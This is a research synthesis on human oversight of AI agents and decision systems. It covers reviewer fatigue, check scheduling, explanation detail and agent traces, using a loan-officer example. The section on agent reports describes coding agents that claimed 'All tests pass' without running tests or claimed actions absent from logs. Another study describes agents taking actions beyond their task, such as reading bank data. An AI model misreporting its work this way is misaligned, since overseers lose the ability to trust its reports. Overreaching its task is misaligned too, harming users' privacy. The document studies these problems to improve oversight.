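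Companies that sell AI agents already sort actions partly in this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Impact and uncertainty cover the first two terms of the formula. The third also matters, because a prompt about a dangerous command takes up the user's attention without preventing harm if the user can't tell that the command is dangerous.

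### A reviewer who gets tired

The loan example treats reviewers as equally reliable all month. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each case. The simulation uses 125 actions that a programming agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled each one as safe, as needing approval, or as one to block. A piece of software scores each action for risk, and it either lets the action run or sends it to a person. Turan assigned these costs to its choices:

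| Label | Software lets the action run | Software sends it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Under these penalties alone, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. A needless interruption has a penalty of 1 and a missed danger has a penalty of up to 50, and the penalties in the table are set as if the person decides correctly.

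Turan then dropped that assumption and gave the reviewer this reliability at review number ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, measured in reviews, whereas in *Flow-by-Flow* it stood for hours. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, and then her accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further one. She catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

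| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through than sending 64% to 72%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions handles about the last 60 at 20% reliability. If she sees 64%, or 80 actions, she handles only about 16 at that reliability. The software lets some dangerous actions run among the other 45, but fatigue would have made her miss more.

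This result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, as Turan acknowledges. Nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers, and it has no term for rest, so breaks have no effect in the model. The 125 actions are also a small set that Turan chose to be difficult, and their labels reflect one person's judgement. When Turan had an AI model label the actions in three roles, such as a cautious reviewer and a pragmatic one, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

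The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but people make many. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the planted commands. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make only 12 approval decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden actions. With the best of four interfaces, they still approved 24.2%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

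The best share of cases to send to a person can stay the same even if fresh reviewers make mistakes. If every reliability on Turan's curve were 40% lower, a person would prevent 40% less harm under every policy, and the policies would keep the same order. The choice depends much more on how reliability declines as workload grows. If reviewers are poor at the task but don't get worse with more cases, sending them fewer won't make them more accurate.

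One experiment found no gain from asking people to review fewer actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. For another group of 44, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent only the other ten for review, including all seven excessive ones. The group that reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, and the group that reviewed ten blocked 53.9%, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size.

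The group with ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 in the other group, but the extra time didn't help. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, since the lowest catch rate in Anthropic's experiment came after 50 or more. Or perhaps people approved the extra actions because they seemed useful, in which case a rested person would approve them too.

### When to interrupt a long task

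When an agent works through many steps, there is also the question of when it should stop for a check. Checking every step is slow, but if the only check comes at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents and found that most began by confirming whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from that point.

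Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses the checks that minimize the total time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes equally long at every step, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j) + Σ P(first error is at step m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

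The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j, and V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end with the best choice of later checks. The square brackets contain the time needed to handle an error at step m. The user inspects m − i steps to find it and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The last term accounts for the chance that the redone steps also fail. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each point.

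A task with two steps shows the trade-off. Suppose the agent gets each step right 80% of the time and makes no more mistakes after a correction. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing a step takes 120. This example leaves out the time the user needs to explain the correction, which is the same either way.

With one check at the end, the user always spends 10 seconds confirming. There is a 20% chance that step 1 was wrong, which adds 5 seconds of inspection and 240 seconds to redo both steps. There is a 16% chance that only step 2 was wrong, which adds 10 seconds of inspection and 120 seconds to redo that step. The expected total is 10 + 0.2 × 245 + 0.16 × 130, or about 80 seconds. With a check after each step, confirming takes 20 seconds, and an error in either step adds 125 seconds. The expected total is 20 + 0.36 × 125 = 65 seconds.

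The extra check saves 15 seconds because it stops the agent from building on a faulty first step. If redoing a step takes only 20 seconds, the total is about 24 seconds with one check and 29 with two, so the extra check is not worth making.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but intermediate checks made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

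The paired trials behind that average all contained an error. In a run without errors, the extra checks only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller, and it would shrink further as agents improved. About 78% of the time in the experiment was spent waiting for the agent. People using intermediate checks spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to remember. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs might therefore prefer fewer interruptions, even if the task finishes later.

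The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognize an error, but participants missed one in 5 of the 40 trials in the preliminary study. It counts only time, so a wrong grocery item and a payment to the wrong person differ only in how long they take to redo. For a 16-step task in which the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the model recommends a single check at the end. About 15% of such runs would contain an error by then. That is tolerable if the user can redo the work, but not if the agent sent money to a stranger at step 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

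Most organizations still let their agents take fairly few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Approving a plan or a finished batch

One decision can also cover many steps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the research system ACE replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision about an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial programming agent, asks its user to approve a plan at the start and the resulting code changes at the end.

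This saves attention and can also reveal errors that are hard to see in a single step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send the auditor the report. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine by itself. The user can see that it breaks her instruction only if she connects it with the earlier step.

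But people don't reliably judge plans well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some could edit the assistant's plan before it started, and some could step in while it carried the plan out. In one task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Nobody got a correct result without editing that plan, and 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

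Editing made good plans worse. Three of the six plans started with a perfect quality score of 5, and participants who could edit them lowered the averages to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants also tended to trust the flawed plans because they looked plausible. Reviewing a plan therefore takes the user's time and may also introduce errors.

A correct plan is also weak evidence that the agent will follow it well. In another task, the plan correctly included selecting a travel itinerary, but the assistant usually selected one that didn't match the user's request. Only 6% of participants got the right result when they left both the plan and its execution to the assistant. Letting them edit the plan didn't help, because it was already correct. Letting them step in during execution raised the figure to 23%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

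Some systems group actions by kind and let the user set a rule for each kind in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than people who judged every action. The rules themselves let little of it through, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, against 40% in the group that judged every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

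The lender can group finished decisions instead. An officer who opens 30 refusals of self-employed applicants together may notice that the system has read annual income as monthly income in several of them, a mistake she might dismiss as a typing error if she saw it in only one file. Isolated mistakes are much harder to find this way. If she samples 10 files from a batch of 50, she has a 92% chance of including at least one affected file when a fault affects 10 of the 50, but a 20% chance when it affects only one.

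Batch review also happens after the refusals have gone out. This matters little for an overdraft that the lender can grant a week later, but an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may have lost the house by then. The lender could review refusals of small amounts in batches and have an officer check the riskiest mortgage refusals one at a time before the letters go out.

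## When detailed explanations help and when they hide errors

An officer who checks a mortgage refusal before the letter goes out will usually see the system's explanation beside the file. Suppose it reads, "Refused because monthly debt payments are 57% of monthly income." The system divided the applicant's monthly debt payments of 1,200 by an income of 2,100. Her payslip shows an income of 3,100, which puts the payments at 39%, well under the lender's limit of 50%. The explanation correctly describes what the system did, but the refusal is wrong.

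To catch the mistake, the officer has to read the explanation, compare it with the file and notice the mismatch. Extra detail can interfere with each of these steps. She may stop reading a list of forty weighted factors before she gets to income. If the list shows income only as "minus 18 points", she has to convert the points back into an amount before comparing it with the payslip. And if she follows the whole calculation and finds that it adds up, she may mistake checking the arithmetic for checking the case.

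That feeling is close to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a system in more detail than they do. According to *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025), it can lead people to infer things that an explanation doesn't tell them. Most research has tried to make explanations clearer and more informative, and has paid less attention to these false inferences.

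Too little detail also hides errors. The sentence about 57% contains no income figure, so even an attentive officer has nothing to compare with the payslip. Adding the figures 1,200 and 2,100 would fix that, but adding the other factors probably wouldn't help.

### A visible formula and an overpriced apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online, most of them helped by a model, estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

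Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and, with one exception, the same predictions. The researchers varied how they presented the model. It used either two of the eight facts or all of them. It was also either clear, with its formula on the screen, or a black box, with the formula hidden. The clear two-fact model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

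This formula does not include the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,516,000, and $700,000 of that comes from the second and third bathrooms. The researchers made up this apartment to see how much people would mark down an unreasonable price.

People who saw the formula for the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's formula corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw a black box.

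The formula d ≈ 2t/√df converts the published test statistics into Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Here t is the test statistic and df is roughly the number of participants. A positive d in this table means that people with a clear model corrected the price less.

| Experiment | Apartment | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 726 sq ft | 0.19 |
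| 2: prices scaled down to typical US levels | 726 sq ft | 0.34 |
| 3: participants estimated every price before seeing the model | 726 sq ft | 0.01 |
| 4: no warning | 726 sq ft | 0.37 |
| 4: no warning | 350 sq ft | 0.35 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | 726 sq ft | 0.00 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | 350 sq ft | 0.17 |

A gap of 0.35 is modest. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a black box would correct the price further than a randomly chosen person with a clear model about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the formula made no difference.

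Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. One was anchoring, the tendency to keep later estimates close to an earlier number. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. People with the clear model could calculate its prediction, so they guessed high. People with the black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, participants didn't guess the prediction first and the gap remained, so anchoring can't be the whole cause.

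The other suspected cause was overload, in which a display full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment. To test this, the researchers showed half of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people depart further from the model's price (d of about 0.35). It also removed the gap between clear and black-box models for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it cut the gap from 0.35 to 0.17, but with groups of about 200, that change could easily be due to chance.

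The result fits the overload account, but the researchers did not measure cognitive load. If the amount of information were the problem, people should miss the mistake much more often with an eight-term formula than with a two-term one, and the researchers saw no strong effect like that. Perhaps the formula also persuades people. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept the high price, and the message may work by suggesting that this reason doesn't apply here. Under either explanation, pointing out the odd feature of the case is a better use of screen space than showing the formula.

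On ordinary apartments, of the four groups, the people who saw the clear model with all eight facts were the least able to predict its output, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors. This comparison was not planned in advance, but the pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments.

The evidence is more mixed for a less unusual apartment, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1,190,000. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one. On the measure the researchers chose in advance, people with clear models and people with black-box models did equally badly, but in a later comparison with the actual sale price, those with clear models did worse.

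The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee to price homes. A loan officer who has read thousands of payslips may spot an odd income without a red message, although she loses some of that advantage if she no longer assesses applications herself.

### Is there a best length?

Many AI systems now explain their answers in prose of any length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, most of them in analytical or decision-making jobs, to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven, the researchers put a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning, so the answer contradicted itself. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers afterwards sorted them into thirds by length.

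The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer wrong | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| AI's answer correct | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

People detected errors best in medium-length answers, but at 54% they were barely better than chance. With short and long answers they did worse than chance, which means the wrong answers misled them. The reasoning and the conclusion that contradicted it were both in front of them, so they didn't need to open another file to find the mistake. Some did notice it, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

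The case for a medium length is weak, however. The seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, leaving two or three for each, so a single easy question could produce the peak in the middle. The intervals overlap, and the lengths were whatever the model happened to write. Even the "long" answers would fit in one paragraph. Longer answers also took more time to read, so Friedman and colleagues can't tell whether the extra information, the extra time or tiredness made the difference.

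A much larger study found that long answers were not consistently harder to understand than short ones. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 real conversations about money and health, nearly all of them with ChatGPT, and counted how often users repeated a request or said an answer was confusing. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. In conversations about money, users doing complex research had about twice the odds of repeating a request.

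The study was observational, so the users who got long answers may have asked harder questions. Its measure, repeated questions, also captures only the problems that users notice. This matters for oversight because a user who is convinced by a false answer asks nothing further, and the conversation looks like a success.

Some writers describe a general inverted U, in which performance improves with a little transparency and falls with too much. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) attributes this finding to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), but that study's main results do not include a curve relating performance to the amount of explanation. The study tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI recommendation, and its main results concern overreliance, user preference and differences between people.

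Margondai and Mouloua also present a curve of their own, which comes from a simulation with no participants. They assumed that the quality of a decision depends on the level of information I in this way:

Q(I) = 10 × I × exp(−0.04 × I²)

This function rises and then falls regardless of how people behave, so the simulation can't show that real decisions follow the same pattern. With these values, the function peaks at an information level of about 3.5, but the results table shows the best quality at level 2. Neither level corresponds to a measured amount of explanation, so designers shouldn't use either to set message length.

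### What detail does to trust

The best-known evidence that both too little and too much information can do harm is about trust. In an experiment reported in *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec gave students one of three levels of explanation of how a system had calculated their grades from their classmates' assessments. The experiment involved 103 students on the online platform Coursera, according to WARC, a marketing research publisher.

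Kizilcec found that students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. But giving them too much information reduced the trust that the explanation had preserved. Among students who got the grade they expected, trust was about the same at every level of explanation, perhaps because they had no reason to study the explanation closely.

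The rise and fall in trust appeared only among disappointed students, who are in a position more like a refused loan applicant's than a loan officer's. If the system had given a student the wrong grade, an explanation that restored her trust would have made things worse by making her less likely to object.

What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people with the clear two-fact model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-fact black box did, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

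Later work suggests that extra material doesn't reliably raise trust. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one of six additions: a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request to state their own confidence, questions written by the AI, or a chart comparing the AI's past performance with theirs. Eighteen people tried each addition.

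Average trust ratings fell in all six groups, by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. Only one fall was statistically significant, and with six comparisons there is about a 26% chance of at least one such result by luck. The paper attributes the significant fall to the performance chart in its table but to the AI's questions in its text. According to the abstract, some designs improved trust, but the ratings in the table do not support this.

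The fall in trust might be a good sign, because the AI's suggestion was wrong for 22.5% of the answers and people may have been learning that it makes mistakes. The experiment had no group that went through all the questions without any of the six additions, so it can't show whether the additions or the AI's mistakes lowered the trust ratings.

The way participants used the suggestions is more worrying. In 203 cases, they first answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong suggestion from the AI. They switched to a wrong answer in 94 of those cases, or 46%. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected it only 42% of the time. Overall, their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time. An average trust rating would not reveal that the same group relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

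Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy in this experiment, but showing questions written by the AI did not. Chen and colleagues estimated from the designs that these questions gave users the most to process. However, participants' ratings of consistency and mental load did not differ significantly between the six groups.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Earlier studies generally found that explanations don't stop people from accepting wrong AI output. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggest that explanations only sometimes help because people compare the effort of checking with what they would gain from it. On this account, an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

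The idea can be written as a rough rule for when a person will check:

P(wrong) × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

Here P(wrong) is her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong. An alert from the original rule has a 15.5% chance of concerning a wrong refusal. If an officer thinks correcting a wrong refusal is worth an hour of her time, checking the alert is worth 0.155 × 60, or 9.3 minutes. If finding the right payslip and comparing it with the application takes ten minutes, she will let the refusal stand. If the screen shows "Income used: 2,100. Payslip, page 9: 3,100", the comparison takes a few seconds, so she will check.

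A list of forty factors makes checking slower again, because the reviewer must find the income figure before she can compare it with anything. A fluent explanation can also discourage her from checking by making a mistake seem less likely. If she comes to believe that only one in a hundred refusals like this is wrong, checking is worth just 36 seconds of her time, and she won't turn to page nine herself.

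The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this account. When they made the task harder, so that working without an explanation took more effort, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When they made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. Offering a bonus for good performance reduced overreliance. Participants were also willing to give up some money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

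The account also helps explain the apartment experiments. The visible formula made it easy for participants to check the model's arithmetic, which was correct, but it didn't help them work out what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is worth. They received the same fee however well they did, so they had little reason to work that out themselves.

But effort can't fully explain overreliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues claim only that it is partly a strategic choice. Checking whether a conclusion follows from 50 words of reasoning takes less work than checking 150 words, yet people in the study of answer length missed the most errors when the answers were short. That study was small and its result may not hold up, but it suggests that some people accept a contradiction because they never notice it, even when noticing it would have taken a few seconds.

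On this account, the kind of detail in the lender's explanations matters more than the amount. An explanation should give the facts the system used, their sources and any records that conflict with them. A diagram of how the forty factors combine may be accurate, but it won't help an officer discover that an input was false.

### Showing detail only on request

Progressive disclosure means showing a short account first and more detail only when the user asks for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend something like this, hiding the model's formula until the user wants to see it, but they did not test it. Progressive disclosure seems to offer a way to resolve the conflict, because a busy officer can read one line and an auditor can open everything.

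The one direct test, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It studied explanations of an AI system's training data. The 32 participants saw either a summary or a detailed explanation, presented either all at once or through progressive disclosure. Detailed explanations increased cognitive load, but participants still preferred them and rated the system as fairer, more trustworthy and easier to understand. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, but it did improve participants' sense that they had learned something.

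The project page *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (Anik, 2026) describes the study as finding a design pattern that resolves the conflict between depth and accessibility. The published abstract doesn't support so strong a claim, since cognitive load remained. The study also had only 32 participants, too few to rule out a modest reduction in load from progressive disclosure.

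Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimizing it. Their work is the best evidence against one-line explanations, and their advice makes sense for people who want to judge a system as a whole. For example, someone deciding whether to trust a lender's data has good reason to want to know where it came from. But feeling that one understands a system is different from catching its mistakes, as the first apartment experiment showed.

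Progressive disclosure also depends on what the first screen contains. In *Progressive Disclosure*, an essay for interface designers, Nielsen warns that doing it badly is worse than not doing it at all, and that hiding the wrong things is a common mistake. He advises designers to decide what to hide based on how often people use each feature.

Moving rarely used features off the first screen is good advice for a menu of commands, but it can go wrong in an oversight interface. Most files contain no conflict between the application and the payslip, so officers would rarely need a panel that shows one. If a designer moved the panel for that reason, an officer would see only "57% of monthly income", find nothing suspicious and have no reason to click.

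The first screen should therefore show whatever would make an officer want to look further. For most refusals, that could be the main reason and the two or three figures behind it. If the system finds a conflicting record or an unusual combination of facts, the warning should appear there too. The weights of the other factors can go behind a link for officers who have questions about them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

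Another approach changes when people see the AI's output. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think. For example, an interface might ask an officer for her own decision before showing her the system's, or make her wait before the recommendation appears.

Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people an explanation with the recommendation. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that asks users which oversight interface they prefer could therefore choose one that lets more mistakes through.

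Chen and colleagues found a similar dislike of extra effort. People rated the AI's questions much lower for ease and usefulness than a plain written explanation, with average scores of 3.9 and 5.4. The questions didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so extra work helps only if it directs people to something that would reveal a mistake.

Cognitive forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. If the lender uses it, officers who click through files quickly may improve less than those who already like to examine them. Buçinca and colleagues call for more research on how much forcing to use and when.

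The third apartment experiment gives some further support for asking people to decide first. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they learned there would be a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people with clear models corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment about as much as people with black boxes did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making their own estimates may have led people to notice the odd layout. But the experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways. For instance, participants could see their own first price estimate when they made their final one, whereas earlier participants saw their guess at the model's prediction.

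Collecting a first estimate also shows how far a person moves towards the AI. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has moved $300,000 of the $700,000 toward the prediction, which gives a weight of advice of 0.43. If she had started at $1,100,000 and stayed there, her final answer would be just as far from the model's, but the weight would be zero because the model didn't influence her. The experiment found no significant difference in weight of advice between the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box.

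For the lender, the main drawback of asking for a first decision is the extra time it takes. An officer who has to assess every flagged application before seeing the system's reasons can't use them to find the doubtful figure quickly. The lender might therefore reserve the procedure for large mortgages and show the conflicting figures straight away on smaller loans.

A first decision also becomes less independent as people get used to the system. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-fact model soon made estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that they had learned the formula from earlier examples and were applying it themselves, including its $350,000 for every bathroom. A loan officer who has read the system's reasons for a year may likewise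 judge a self-employed applicant by the system's rule before it has shown her anything. To get an independent opinion, the lender would need to give some files to an officer who doesn't work with the system every day.

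## Reviewing the record of what an AI agent did

An explanation accounts for one output, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to reach it. Suppose the lender has an agent prepare the files of self-employed applicants. For each applicant, the agent reads the business accounts, looks up the company in a public register, works out an average income and leaves the loan officer a note saying "Income verified at 2,900 a month." The agent could have made a mistake at any step, so to check the figure, she needs a record of what it did.

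### How a trace differs from an audit trail

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research system from Microsoft that illustrates where a trace comes from. The user types in a task, and a lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan in plain-language steps. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before the work starts. The Orchestrator then instructs other agents, such as one that controls a web browser and one that writes and runs code. The browser agent sends back a list of its actions and a screenshot of the page. When a step is complete, the interface folds the actions in that step under a heading, and at the end the Orchestrator writes a final answer.

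A language model writes the plan, the commentary, the summaries and the final answer, and any of them can be wrong. Ordinary software records the tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other programs, such as "open this page") and takes the screenshots, so these are better evidence of what the agent did, though they don't show whether it was the right thing to do.

An audit trail has to remain available after the session ends. Magentic-UI stores the user's chat history and interactions in a database and regularly saves the state of its agents, which lets people resume a task later. An auditor reviewing the task a year later would also need to know which version of the model was running, who approved each risky action and what the web pages showed at the time. A link is enough for a user who checks the answer the same afternoon, but the page may change before an audit, so the audit trail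 needs a stored copy.

### When the agent's report doesn't match the log

Many users read only the agent's closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logged tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. In a typical session, the agent made 59 tool calls and its report contained four claims. On average, a report covered 9.4% of the calls. This figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one call, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 calls, and a useful report has to be much shorter than the log anyway.

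A more serious problem is when an agent reports a result but the log doesn't show the action that would have produced it. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files for text but had not run any tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command that would do so.

The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36. They chose the sample to cover each kind of verdict from an AI model meant to check claims automatically, so the study can't show how common unsupported claims are in reports generally. The model was too lenient and accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check found unsupported.

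Agents also dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. This result is coarse because the comparison used only six broad kinds of action, such as reading and writing. Still, a report that matches the plan an officer approved doesn't prove that the agent followed that plan.

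### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The researchers first watched people use the ordinary trace. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online cart, collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and calculating how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts ended with a wrong result. In the failed pizza attempt, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

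The family in the aquarium task had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits a year. If the two-year-old gets in free, the sum is:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − cost of the passes

With invented prices of $40 for an adult, $30 for a child and $300 for the passes, the family saves 4 × $110 − $300, or $140. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. If it guessed $20, it would report a saving of $100.

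In the full trace, the guess is a line or two among many clicks, page descriptions and screenshots. Three of the six participants missed it, and the three who noticed it didn't get the right answer either. A short summary might read, "Found the ticket prices, found the price of the passes, multiplied the daily cost by four and subtracted." These are steps a sensible person would take, but the summary leaves out the guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma, because a list of steps detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelms people, while a summary can hide the errors.

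Some of the trouble came from ambiguity in the question. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, but the agent assumed that the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed this assumption. Ticket prices also varied by day, and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. More detail about the agent's clicks can't settle which price to use, because that depends on what the family wants.

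The study had no second display for comparison, so it can't show how many of these errors a better trace would have prevented.

### Summaries that look reasonable

The researchers next prepared three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium task, it would list the estimated child's price and the family's place of residence on separate lines.

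Twelve people used each display to judge three finished tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the earlier study.

| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

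People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which displays the process most prominently, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

However, each display came with its own tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers are based on 23 judgements per display, so the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements. People also took more than two minutes longer per task with the specification than with the flowchart, and they went back to the original trace more often. Some said they had lost track of what the agent had been doing.

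### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

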